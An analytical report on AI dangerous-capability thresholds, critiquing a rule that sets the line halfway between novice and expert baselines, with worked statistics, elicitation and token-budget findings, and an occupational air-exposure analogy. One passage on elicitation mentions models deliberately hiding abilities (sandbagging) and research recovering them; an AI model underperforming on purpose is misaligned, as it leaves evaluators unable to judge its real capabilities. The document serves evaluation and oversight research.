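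Cybersecurity competitions often record the time until the first team solves a problem, known as "first blood". Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, relied mainly on these times to estimate how long tasks take people. He later agreed with a commenter that they represent the fastest group, not a typical expert, and that this could help explain why his estimates of AI ability were lower than METR's for software engineering. A task that took the winners 20 minutes might take most professionals an hour, so the winning time can understate the ability of a model that solves it.

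The experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how much a threshold can depend on whether the expert baseline is the average or the best score. Ten professionals earned points for the severity and technical complexity of each flaw they found. Their totals ranged from 25.4 to 111.4, with an average of 61 and a median of 59. If untrained people would have found nothing, the threshold halfway between them and the professionals is about 31 using the average and 56 using the best score. One of the AI agents tested, a version of the researchers' own system running on GPT-5, scored 53 by itself, which is well above the first threshold and just below the second.

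The top scorer had also done significant reconnaissance from outside the network before the official start, so the best score partly reflects extra work. Averaging the scores of all ten people reduces the effect of an irregularity like this, but a baseline set by the best attempt includes it in full.

### The non-expert baseline

Researchers have put much less effort into the non-expert baseline, although an error there moves the threshold just as far. "Non-expert" is at least as vague as "expert". Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have completed upper secondary school. The attacker in Karnofsky's worked example has a college education. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial with 157 people to study attackers below expert level. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*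 describes other research that separates novices from "technical users", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

Which of these groups is right depends on whom the developer is worried about, but the developer should measure the baseline and the model's effect with the same group. Suppose ordinary adults score 20 on a test, biology graduates score 35, and experts score 60. A threshold halfway to the expert score is 40 for the adults and 47.5 for the graduates. If graduates score 41 with the model, they have covered about a quarter of the distance to the experts. A developer who compared their score with the threshold for ordinary adults would wrongly conclude that the model had crossed it.

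TasteVal has no non-expert participants. Its lower baseline is a deliberately weak solution that the researchers made by hand. They rescale results so that this solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1, which puts the halfway point at 0.5. This scale is convenient for tracking models, but nobody knows where a real novice would fall on it. Jaffe and Sherburn expect that any serious attempt would beat the weak solution. If novices scored 0.3, the halfway point between novices and experts would be 0.65.

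Random guessing on WMDP, a multiple-choice test, scores about 25 percent, so with an expert baseline of 60 percent the threshold is at least 42.5 percent. Real novices may do better than chance. Rodriques warns that models can gain points by ruling out implausible answers without knowing the right one, and people can do the same. A novice who could always eliminate one of the four options would score about 33 percent, which would raise the threshold to about 47 percent.

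Evaluators sometimes correct scores for guessing, so that chance performance becomes zero. If they do, they must correct every score. If they entered zero for the novices but left the experts at 60, a threshold halfway between the two would be 30, which is only 5 points above chance on WMDP.

Internet access matters because people without the model would still have a search engine. Suppose novices score 15 from memory and 30 with the internet, and experts score 60. A threshold halfway between novices and experts would be 37.5 using the memory baseline and 45 using the internet baseline. A chatbot that only saved its users a search could raise their score from 15 to 30, two-thirds of the way to the 37.5 threshold. The non-expert group should therefore have the internet, enough time to use it and a reason to keep looking. If participants give up early, the baseline will be too low.

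Whether the halfway rule is usable on VCT depends largely on the non-expert baseline. Experts score 22.1 percent, so the gap between the baselines is under 20 points unless non-experts score about 2 percent or less. The 10-point floor in the rule by Raman and colleagues would therefore almost always apply, and the threshold would be the non-expert score plus 10 points. If non-experts scored more than about 12 percent, the threshold would be above expert level and leave no safety margin.

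### How errors in the baselines affect the threshold

Even a well-chosen group is only a sample, and another group of equally good experts would have scored somewhat differently. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is the spread of individual scores (their standard deviation) divided by the square root of the number of people. The halfway threshold is the average of the two baselines. If different people set each baseline, so that the errors are independent, its standard error is

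SE(T) = ½√(SE_N² + SE_E²)

where SE_N and SE_E are the standard errors of the non-expert and expert baselines.

Suppose the scores of ten experts have a standard deviation of 15 points and those of thirty novices have a standard deviation of 12. The standard error is 15/√10, or about 4.7 points, for the experts and 12/√30, or about 2.2 points, for the novices. The formula then gives a standard error of about 2.6 points for the threshold, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice that far, or 5 points, in each direction. If novices average 20 and experts 60, the calculated threshold is 40, but the true midpoint could plausibly be 35 or 45.

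Most of this uncertainty comes from the experts, who are fewer and more varied. Doubling their number to twenty narrows the range to about 4 points either way, while doubling the novices to sixty barely changes it. A developer with money for more participants is usually better off spending it on experts, although they cost more per person.

A threshold set halfway between the novice and expert baselines is less uncertain than one set at expert level. The expert-level threshold depends entirely on the expert baseline and would be uncertain by about 9 points in this example. The halfway threshold also averages in the novice baseline, which is better measured.

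The score compared with the threshold has its own error. If another thirty novices use the model and their scores also have a spread of 12 points, the difference between their average and the threshold is uncertain by about 7 points either way. An average of 44 would be over the threshold of 40, but the evidence would be too weak to show that the model had brought novices halfway to expert performance. The developer would have to decide in advance how to treat such a result.

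Using the top expert's score instead of the experts' average can move the threshold more than all this random error does. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten experts will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about 23 points, which raises a threshold halfway between the novice and expert baselines by about 11.5 points. The table compares the two approaches for different numbers of experts, with thirty novices in each case.

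| Number of experts | Uncertainty of the threshold if based on the average expert | Rise in the threshold if based on the top expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 points either way | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 6.9 points either way | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 5.1 points either way | 11.5 points |
| 30 | 3.4 points either way | 15.3 points |

When a threshold is set at a fraction of the best expert score, recruiting more experts tends to raise it. Two developers with the same test and equally skilled experts could therefore get different thresholds because one recruited more people. Averages avoid this problem and become more precise as the sample grows. The uncertainty of the best score is also harder to calculate, which is why Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile of their human sample to its maximum.

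The formula accounts only for chance variation in who took part. If the experts were tired, badly paid or from the wrong speciality, testing more people under the same conditions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. OpenAI's median and consensus scores for tacit knowledge differ by 23 points, enough to move a halfway threshold by 11.5 points, and a larger sample would not resolve which score to use.

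### What developers should report

Outsiders can judge a baseline only if the developer explains how it obtained it. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to draw up STREAM. For each human baseline, they want the developer to publish at least the number of participants, their qualifications and scores, the time allowed and the resources available. For full marks, the developer must also report how it recruited and motivated the participants, the statistical uncertainty, the time people typically spent on a question and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test.

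STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, draws on a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and co-authors. The problems it takes from the review include samples too small to give a reliable estimate, and claims of "above human average" performance that don't specify which humans. Evaluators also shorten tests for people to save money, which makes the scores less comparable with a model's. To avoid samples that are too small, evaluators can calculate beforehand how many participants they need to detect a difference of a given size. Even a fairly large panel can leave a wide confidence interval. In a fictional report that McCaslin and colleagues wrote as an example of good practice, 15 experts average 62 percent, with a confidence interval from 51.7 to 72.3.

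Actual reports often omit such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard. All three include some of the recommended information, but inconsistently, and a few items appear in none of them. Reports on benchmarks for other capabilities have the same problem. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviews the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people taking the test.

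STREAM isn't designed for the halfway rule, and a developer can meet its requirements for human baselines with experts alone. To calculate a halfway threshold and its uncertainty, a reader would need the same information about non-experts, including the number of people and the spread of their scores.

When a human baseline is impractical, for example because export controls restrict who may see the questions, McCaslin and colleagues accept an alternative, such as a panel of specialists who agree on which scores would be worrying. Such a panel could choose a threshold without measuring either baseline. Developers whose models are less capable than the leading ones may also compare them with stronger models. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can lead to "ratcheting", in which each model looks acceptable beside a stronger one while all of them become more capable.

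## The arguments for placing the line below expert level

Raman and colleagues justify a safety margin by arguing that risks are hard to estimate, that tests may not bring out everything a model can do, and that AI risks are growing in kind and scale. The fuller case, which also draws on related work, has five premises: tests understate ability, safeguards fail, harm may begin before a model matches experts, models improve between tests, and scores are uncertain. Together these are a good reason to leave some margin, but a much weaker reason to make it half the distance between novices and experts. Several of them also suggest that the margin should differ from model to model.

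### Tests understate what models can do

The best recent figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much six models from Anthropic and OpenAI improved when they could use more tokens than published evaluations usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
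|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

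The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. That doesn't explain the HealthBench result, where a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. The two large averages are also uncertain, because the spread around each is nearly as wide as the average itself and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

Letting the models submit more than one answer raised success rates by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam). But McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. A novice with a dozen conflicting answers is usually not told which, if any, is right. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

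The effect is largest in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, which here means how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. One simulated network attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens. In a study of this attack and a simulated attack on an industrial control system, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

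Tokens are only one part of elicitation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompts, added tools and further training on a specific skill. Most of them improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the further training typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR result that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agentic tasks. A model might also hide an ability on purpose, although *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports recovering nearly all the hidden performance of eleven small models trained to do this.

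One objection is that a developer who elicits poorly should elicit better. If a model reaches 14 hours with a large budget, the developer can use that result instead of subtracting an allowance from the 2-hour one. A fixed margin is the same for careless and thorough tests, so it gives developers little reason to run thorough ones.

This is right about everything a developer could have tried, but it doesn't cover tools that nobody has invented yet. Those tools matter most for a model whose weights are public, because users can keep adding to it for years. An allowance for under-elicitation should therefore be smaller after a thorough test and larger for an open-weight model. It should probably also depend on the field. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Feedback in laboratory biology is slow and noisy, so the gains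 there may be closer to those in medicine than to those in cybersecurity. But this is a guess, and Humanity's Last Exam had the largest gain in the table even though models can't check their answers to it by running code.

### Safeguards fail, and published weights stay public

A model that refuses dangerous requests can score low on a test and still be dangerous. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) includes a biology test on which experts score about 20 percent. The released models scored about zero because they always refused to answer, so their scores are almost no evidence of what someone could get from them after training the refusals away.

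Raman and colleagues consider virtually all current guardrails unreliable, and they offer this as a reason for setting the threshold below expert level. But unreliable guardrails don't show that the threshold should be lower. If danger really does begin at expert level, a model below that level is harmless even without guardrails, so their failure is dangerous only in models above it. Weak guardrails are a reason to test models with their refusals removed and to be strict with models that cross the threshold.

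Some mistakes are permanent, which supports a lower threshold. A company that discovers after release that it misjudged a model can withdraw it if it runs on the company's own servers, but can neither monitor nor withdraw it if the company has published the weights. Missing a dangerous capability therefore does more harm with an open-weight model, and it makes sense to accept more false alarms to avoid it. Raman and colleagues say that the margin matters especially for open-weight models. In a footnote, they also suggest drawing a firm line earlier for weapons than for cyberattacks, since physical defences are usually slower and more expensive to build than software patches. Both points are sensible, and together they imply that the margin should vary with the type of release and the type of danger.

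Defenders of open release argue instead that comparable models are already public, so another one at the same level adds little danger. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the Code World Model performs roughly as well as the human expert baseline on tests of virology and of work with human pathogens, but no better than other open models. By November 2026, all the models compared in the *Beam Model Technical Report* exceeded the expert reference on the pathogen test, with scores from 48.3 to 61 percent.

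Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, and McCaslin and colleagues describe the same worry as "ratcheting". The worry is justified for a long series of releases, in which each model can be slightly more capable than the last. But the defenders are right about a single model that is no better than those already available, because holding it back doesn't remove the others.

### Partial help for many people

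The third premise is that a model well short of an expert adviser could do more harm than a better one if it has more malicious users. Suppose full expert help gives each of 5 attackers a 40 percent chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 2. If partial help gives each of 200 attackers a 2 percent chance, the expected number is 4.

However, weapons projects have many steps, and someone who is fairly good at each step will still usually fail at the whole project. In the earlier example, a novice succeeds at each step 50 percent of the time, an expert 90 percent and someone halfway between them 70 percent. If the project has ten steps instead of five, the novice completes it about 0.1 percent of the time, the expert 35 percent and the person in between 2.8 percent. The person in between is nearly thirty times as likely to succeed as the novice, but only about one-twelfth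 as likely as the expert. In this example, help that raises novices halfway to expert level is more dangerous than help that raises them all the way only if it reaches more than twelve times as many attackers.

The argument depends on how many people would try, how often they could try again, and how much a model can help with obstacles other than knowledge. Developers know little about any of this. Raman and colleagues accept that giving novices weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the novices' chance of success stayed near zero, for example because they couldn't get the materials. They set their thresholds conservatively because they have no reliable estimate of that chance. This caution is reasonable, but evidence that partial help is dangerous has to come from trials with people.

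The other four premises give reasons to set the threshold some distance below the danger level, while this one implies that the danger level is itself below expert level. If this premise is true, the margin should be measured from the danger level rather than from expert level. Suppose novices score 20, experts score 60 and serious danger begins at 45. A halfway threshold of 40 is 20 points below expert level but leaves a margin of only 5. Someone who accepts both this premise and the need for a margin therefore has reason to find out where danger begins, and a halfway threshold may turn out to be too high.

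### Progress between tests

A developer that tests its models every six months could find that one has gone well past the danger level since the last test. Raman and colleagues add that computing power is getting cheaper and expertise in using AI is spreading, so a threshold that is safe today may not be safe by its next review.

This supports a margin in fewer cases than one might expect. A finished model doesn't improve except through the later enhancements that the first premise already covers. A developer that tests every model before release needs no allowance for what the next model will be able to do, because it will test that model too.

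Developers need the margin to prepare. Better security for the weights, or a reliable filter for dangerous requests, can take months to build. A developer that waits until a model has reached the danger level to learn that it needs these protections must either stop work or continue without them. The margin should therefore equal the progress expected during those months, which is hard to predict. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, in the three months to February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons from 8 months to 4.7, and that newer models then surpassed the projection.

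Progress and elicitation also overlap. AISI found that the recent trend in cyber ability is about 60 percent steeper when models get 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A developer that improves its elicitation can therefore reduce its allowance for under-elicitation but may have to increase its allowance for progress. If the developer estimates the two allowances separately and adds them, it could count some improvement twice or miss some.

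### Uncertain scores

A model that scores just below the danger level may actually be above it. A developer can guard against this by keeping the upper end of the confidence interval below the threshold, an option that Raman and colleagues mention, instead of lowering the threshold. Suppose danger begins at an expert score of 60 and a study is uncertain by 7 points either way. Keeping the upper end below 60 already rules out any model whose users average more than 53. If the developer also uses a halfway threshold of 40, the highest acceptable average falls to 33, because the developer has allowed for sampling error twice. Using the confidence interval has the further advantage that the margin shrinks when the developer recruits more people for the study.

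A good answer to this objection is that confidence intervals don't cover the choice between a median and a consensus baseline. On OpenAI's short-answer version of ProtocolQA, that choice moves "expert level" from 42 to 54 percent, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI's paper on worst-case risks, from the same month, instead describes 54 percent as the 80th percentile of expert accuracy. Baselines for cyber tasks have a similar weakness, since AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relies on expert guesses for the rest, which may be too high or too low.

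Some margin for this kind of error is justified even with a confidence bound. The size of the margin has to come from judgement, or from checking how much the result changes under other reasonable choices.

### From "some margin" to one half

Raman and colleagues don't derive the halfway figure, and none of the five premises produces it. One way to check it is to build a margin from its parts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer allows 8 points for imperfect elicitation, 12 for six months of progress and 5 for test error. The total is 25 points. In the notation of the halfway rule, the fraction f that leaves this margin below expert level is

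f = 1 − 25/(E − N)

where E − N is the gap between the expert and non-expert baselines.

| Gap between novices and experts | Share of the gap taken up by a 25-point margin | Resulting threshold, as a fraction of the way to expert level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | one quarter | 0.75 |
| 50 points | one half | 0.5 |
| 30 points | five sixths | 0.17 |
| 25 points | all of it | 0 |

The halfway rule gives exactly the right margin for a 50-point gap. With a 30-point gap, the same allowances would put the threshold only 5 points above what novices can do unaided, and with a 25-point gap even a useless model would reach it. The table also shows that any fixed fraction wrongly ties the margin to the size of the gap. Halving a 30-point gap leaves a margin of 15 points, and halving an 80-point gap leaves 40, even if the developer's elicitation and the speed of progress are the same. The margin is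 therefore smallest on tests that separate experts from novices poorly, where it is least likely to be enough.

The total margin is sensitive to the estimates that make it up. If the gain on HealthBench replaces the assumed 8 points for elicitation, the margin is about 17 points, or 35 percent of a 50-point gap. If the gain on Humanity's Last Exam is used instead, the margin is about 29 points, or 58 percent.

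The result also depends on how the parts are combined. Adding them assumes that all three errors occur at once and in the same direction. If they were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, statisticians would combine them as √(8² + 12² + 5²), which is about 15 points, or half of a 30-point gap. Simple addition is probably more accurate for elicitation and progress, since both nearly always make models more dangerous than the test indicated, while test error can go in either direction.

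Another problem is that the elicitation gains come from models working alone, while the halfway rule concerns novices who use a model. If novices gain only half a point for every point the model gains, the allowances for elicitation and progress fall to 4 and 6 points, and the total margin is 15 points again.

One could still defend a round number, because outsiders can check a fixed fraction far more easily than a company's estimates of its own allowances. The company has an incentive to estimate them low, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. The people who set the trigger for chemicals in workplace air at half the exposure limit faced the same trade-off, and they tried to give the figure a statistical basis.

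### The half-limit trigger for workplace air

In 1975, US regulators proposed an "action level" for several industrial chemicals, set at half the permissible exposure limit, which is the highest average concentration a worker may breathe over an eight-hour day. The American standard for silica dust on construction sites still follows this convention, with a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre and an action level of 25, according to Stromme (2018) in *The silica rule*. Leidel, Busch and Crouse (1975), of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), explain the reasons for choosing half the limit in detail in *Exposure Measurement Action Level and Occupational Environmental Variability*.

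If an employer measures one worker's exposure on one day and finds it below the limit, the worker may still be over the limit on other days, because exposure varies. Leidel and colleagues wanted the employer to be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of days exceeded the limit, so they asked how low a single measurement had to be to provide that confidence.

To answer this, they assumed that a worker's long-run average exposure is stable and that daily exposures follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. The geometric standard deviation (GSD) describes the spread. With a GSD of 1.22, about two-thirds of days fall between the median divided by 1.22 and the median multiplied by 1.22. A GSD of 1 would mean no variation.

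Suppose the limit is 100 units and the GSD is 1.22. For only 5 percent of days to exceed 100, the median day can be no higher than about 72. But the employer doesn't know the median, and exposure may have been unusually low on the day of the measurement. A worker whose median is 72 has a reading below 52 on one day in twenty, so the measurement must be below 52 for the employer to be 95 percent confident that the median is below 72. A small allowance for errors in sampling and chemical analysis lowers this to about 50, half the limit.

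Without that last allowance, the calculation reduces to

action level ÷ limit = GSD^(−3.29)

The exponent is twice 1.645, the number of standard deviations that cuts off 5 percent in one tail of a bell curve. The employer counts this number twice, once to allow for bad days and once to allow for luck in a single measurement.

The action level depends almost entirely on the spread. With a geometric standard deviation of 2, the formula gives an action level of about a tenth of the limit, close to the 0.115 that Leidel and colleagues report. They also calculated the risk that remains when a worker's single measurement is exactly half the limit.

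| Day-to-day spread (GSD) | Chance that at least 5 percent of the worker's days exceed the limit |
|---|---|
| 1.22 | 5% |
| 1.3 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 47% |
| 2.0 | 72% |
| 3.0 | 83% |

Half the limit therefore meets the 95 percent target only in very steady workplaces, those with a spread below 1.22, and Leidel and colleagues thought there were very few of these. In the data they collected, the median spread was about 1.55 for gases and vapours and 1.65 for dusts, although these figures mix day-to-day variation with differences between workers and within a shift. At 1.55, their formula gives a risk of just over 50 percent. They considered a separate action level for each worker but rejected it because an employer would need many samples to estimate each worker's spread. One half was a compromise for convenience, and it usually missed the 95 percent target.

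The compromise is easier to accept because exceeding the action level only leads to more sampling. *Occupational Exposure Sampling Strategy Manual* (Leidel, Busch and Lynch, 1977) describes the action level as a "trigger" for this. Under the proposed rules, if a worker's exposure fell between the action level and the limit, the employer had to measure it at least every two months and could stop after two consecutive readings below the action level, taken at least a week apart. The employer had to reduce the exposure and notify the worker in writing only if a reading exceeded the limit. A false alarm therefore led only to a few extra air samples. In the Berkeley case study on weapons, by contrast, a model that crosses the halfway line poses an intolerable risk, so that line is equivalent to the exposure limit.

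AI testing lacks most of what made the NIOSH calculation possible. Leidel and colleagues had more than 160 measured spreads from real workplaces, all for the same kind of quantity in physical units. Their instruments were also good, since exposure in a plant often varied 10 or 20 times as much as instrument error. With AI models, the choice of test conditions can change the result sevenfold, as AISI's time horizons show. NIOSH also assumed that exposure had no trend, whereas AI models have been improving for as long as people have tested them. Leidel and colleagues warned that their figures didn't cover a steady rise in exposure, or a sudden one such as when a plant closes its doors for winter.

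Occupational exposure limits are also firmer than AI capability thresholds. Many come from studies of how much of a substance makes people ill, but no comparable data link test scores to attacks. *Interpretation and Use of Occupational Exposure Limits* also points out that changing any component of a limit, such as the averaging time, changes the level of protection it gives. Changing the test, expert group or token budget would have the same effect on an AI threshold, and developers change these often.

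Setting a margin for AI on a comparable basis would require a record of how far each model's score at release fell below the scores people later got from it. With several dozen such cases, a developer could choose a margin large enough to cover 95 percent of them. The tests by McFadyen and colleagues are a start, but they covered only six models and no biological weapons work.

### Keeping the threshold at the danger level

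Workplace hygienists have since emphasized better measurement more. *Testing Compliance with OELs for Airborne Substances 2022*, from BOHS, Britain's professional society for the field, calls the 1977 manual pioneering but says that such guidance soon went out of date as understanding of exposure improved. According to ISHN's *AIHA submits comment on OSHA's proposed silica rule*, American hygienists told regulators in 2014 that a single sample can't reliably detect overexposure and that employers should usually take 6 to 10.

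The equivalent position for AI is to keep the threshold where danger begins and account for uncertainty in the tests. Koessler and colleagues come close to this when they recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk models. A threshold set this way has a clear meaning, and a developer that tests more thoroughly gets a more accurate result instead of the same safety margin as everyone else. OpenAI's attempt to estimate the worst case for open-weight models follows a similar approach, as does the confidence bound that Raman and colleagues describe, if a developer applies it to a threshold set where danger begins.

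Forecasts could replace part of the margin too. On its cyber tasks, AISI finds that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points to a model's success rate. Suppose a model succeeds 20 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 25 percent with 4 million. Three more doublings, to 32 million, should bring it to about 40 percent. A developer could compare that forecast with the threshold without paying for the largest test or guessing how much margin to leave. The forecast would be wrong if performance levels off or a new technique changes how much each doubling adds, and AISI still lists forecasting from cheaper runs as an open question.

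Google DeepMind keeps a margin but doesn't fix its size. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company says it may test more often, or adjust the score that raises an alert, if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. An adjustable margin suits an unstable rate of progress better than a constant fraction does, but it leaves a lot to the company's judgment. The review gives the policy a score of 25 percent for explaining how it accounts for later enhancements, and recommends more detail on the forecasts behind the buffer.

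All these alternatives depend on knowing the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous, and nobody has established it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) states that it is "not possible to pinpoint a particular capability level" at which the various severe risks will emerge, and it leaves the exact threshold for severe harm unspecified. Better tests can measure a model's abilities more precisely, but they can't show how much ability is too much. This is the best argument for setting the line well below expert level, though it doesn't favour one half over a third or two-thirds.

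Using two thresholds would mean that no single threshold has to serve every purpose. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes a "yellow line" for early warning, below a "red line" for dangerous abilities. Models under the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need stricter assurance and safety procedures. Other industries also use two thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, as Koessler and colleagues describe, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The lower threshold is a hundredth of the upper one, so half is not a standard ratio.

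A developer could set two thresholds, with the upper one at its best estimate of where danger begins, minus an explicit allowance for errors that better testing can't remove. The halfway rule could serve as the lower one. Once a model crossed it, the developer would have to run the expensive tests and start building safeguards, much as an employer must keep measuring after a reading at half the exposure limit.

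## How much warning time a halfway line gives

A lower threshold is useful as a signal to start building safeguards only if enough time remains to finish them. That warning time is the distance from the threshold to expert level, divided by the rate of progress:

W = (E − T) / r

where E is the expert baseline, T is the threshold and r is the rate at which scores rise, in points per month. If novices score 10 and experts 60, the halfway threshold is 35 and the margin is 25 points. At 2 points a month, the margin lasts about a year. At 4 points a month it lasts about six months, although the threshold and the test are the same.

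The formula assumes a constant rate of progress. If the rate starts at 2 points a month and doubles over each year, the same 25 points take a little over nine months.

In practice, scores rise in jumps because they change mainly when a developer finishes a new model. The first model past the threshold usually scores some way above it, so the time left depends on the gap between that model's score and the expert baseline, which is smaller than E − T. Infrequent testing shortens the warning further. METR's template policy calls for a full evaluation at least every six months, to catch improvements that users and developers make to a finished model. If such an improvement raises a model's score past the threshold just after a test, half of a one-year margin could be gone before the next test.

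### The record on four tests

METR's template lists early scores on two of the biology tests. On ProtocolQA, GPT-4o scored 57.4 percent and o1-preview 73.1 percent, against 79 percent for experts. On BioLP-bench, GPT-4o scored 20 percent and o1 33 percent, against 38.4 percent for experts. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, o1-preview in September and o1 in December.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8 percent on the VCT, about twice the virologists' 22.1 percent. For software and AI research, METR estimates time horizons much as AISI does for cyber tasks, but at a success rate of 50 percent instead of 80. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, gives two of these estimates, about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

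The template gives no non-expert baselines, so the table below uses assumed ones, with two for each of the first two tests. For the METR tasks, the "expert baseline" is an eight-hour working day. The dates are the models' release dates.

| Test | Assumed non-expert score | Halfway threshold | First of these models past halfway | First of these models past experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 25% | 52% | GPT-4o, May 2024 | None by September 2024 |
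| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 40% | 59.5% | o1-preview, September 2024 | None by September 2024 |
| BioLP-bench | 0% | 19.2% | GPT-4o, May 2024 | None by December 2024 |
| BioLP-bench | 10% | 24.2% | o1, December 2024 | None by December 2024 |
| VCT | 5% | 15%, with the 10-point floor | o3, April 2025 | o3, April 2025 |
| METR tasks | 0 hours | 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |

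The date of the first crossing depends heavily on how well non-experts are assumed to score. GPT-4o was past halfway on ProtocolQA if non-experts would have scored below about 36 percent, but on BioLP-bench only if they would have scored below 2 percent. Assuming a somewhat stronger group of non-experts delays the first crossing by four months on one test and seven months on the other.

BioLP-bench also shows how much a jump between models can shorten the warning time. Scores rose 13 points in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1, or about 1.9 points a month. With a non-expert baseline of 10 percent, the halfway threshold is 14.2 points below expert level, a gap that should take more than seven months to close at that rate. But o1 crossed the threshold with a score of 33 percent, only 5.4 points below the experts, which left about three months.

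The ProtocolQA scores use the answer a model gave most often in 32 attempts, while the BioLP-bench scores use a single attempt. Taking the most common answer usually raises a score, so o1 might have come even closer to the experts on BioLP-bench if it had been scored that way. The 32-attempt score is reasonable to use because a real user can ask a question many times. The o1 and o1-preview results also come from versions with safety training, and any refusals would have lowered the scores.

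*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models were mostly below expert baselines on public biology benchmarks in early 2023 and clearly above most of them by mid-2025. Epoch AI considered the ProtocolQA result a weak sign of danger, because the test's designers inserted artificial errors into public protocols and a real attacker could look up the correct version. It thought the VCT was much more informative. But the VCT gave no warning, because o3 had already passed the virologists when its developers published it in April 2025.

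The METR tasks gave outsiders only a little warning. According to the results log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025. Anyone waiting for that result had about seven weeks before Opus 4.6 came out.

All these scores belong to models working alone, so novices using the same models may have crossed the line later or not at all.

### Halfway in task length is one doubling

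To estimate a time horizon, METR has skilled professionals attempt each task and uses a form of average of the successful times as the task's length. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent. An eight-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, which the model usually finishes in much less time.

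Time horizons have grown exponentially, so a fixed fraction of an expert's task length gives the same warning whether the task takes a day or a month. If the horizon doubles every D months and the threshold is a fraction f of the expert's task length, the warning time is

W = D × log₂(1/f)

With f at one half, the warning time is one doubling. METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

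| Threshold, as a share of the expert's task length | Warning if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Warning if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| One quarter | 14 months | 7 months |
| One tenth | 23 months | 12 months |

A developer who wants a year's warning at the latest rate would have to set the threshold at about a tenth of the expert's task length, or 4 hours for a project that takes an expert a 40-hour week.

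Counting in doublings instead of hours gives a much earlier midpoint. Suppose novices can manage tasks that take an expert 15 minutes, and the expert baseline is 40 hours. The midpoint in hours is about 20. The midpoint in doublings is the square root of 0.25 × 40, or about 3.2 hours, which leaves about 13 months at the latest rate before AI reaches the baseline. The midpoint in doublings suits exponential growth better, but few people would call a 3-hour task halfway to a 40-hour one.

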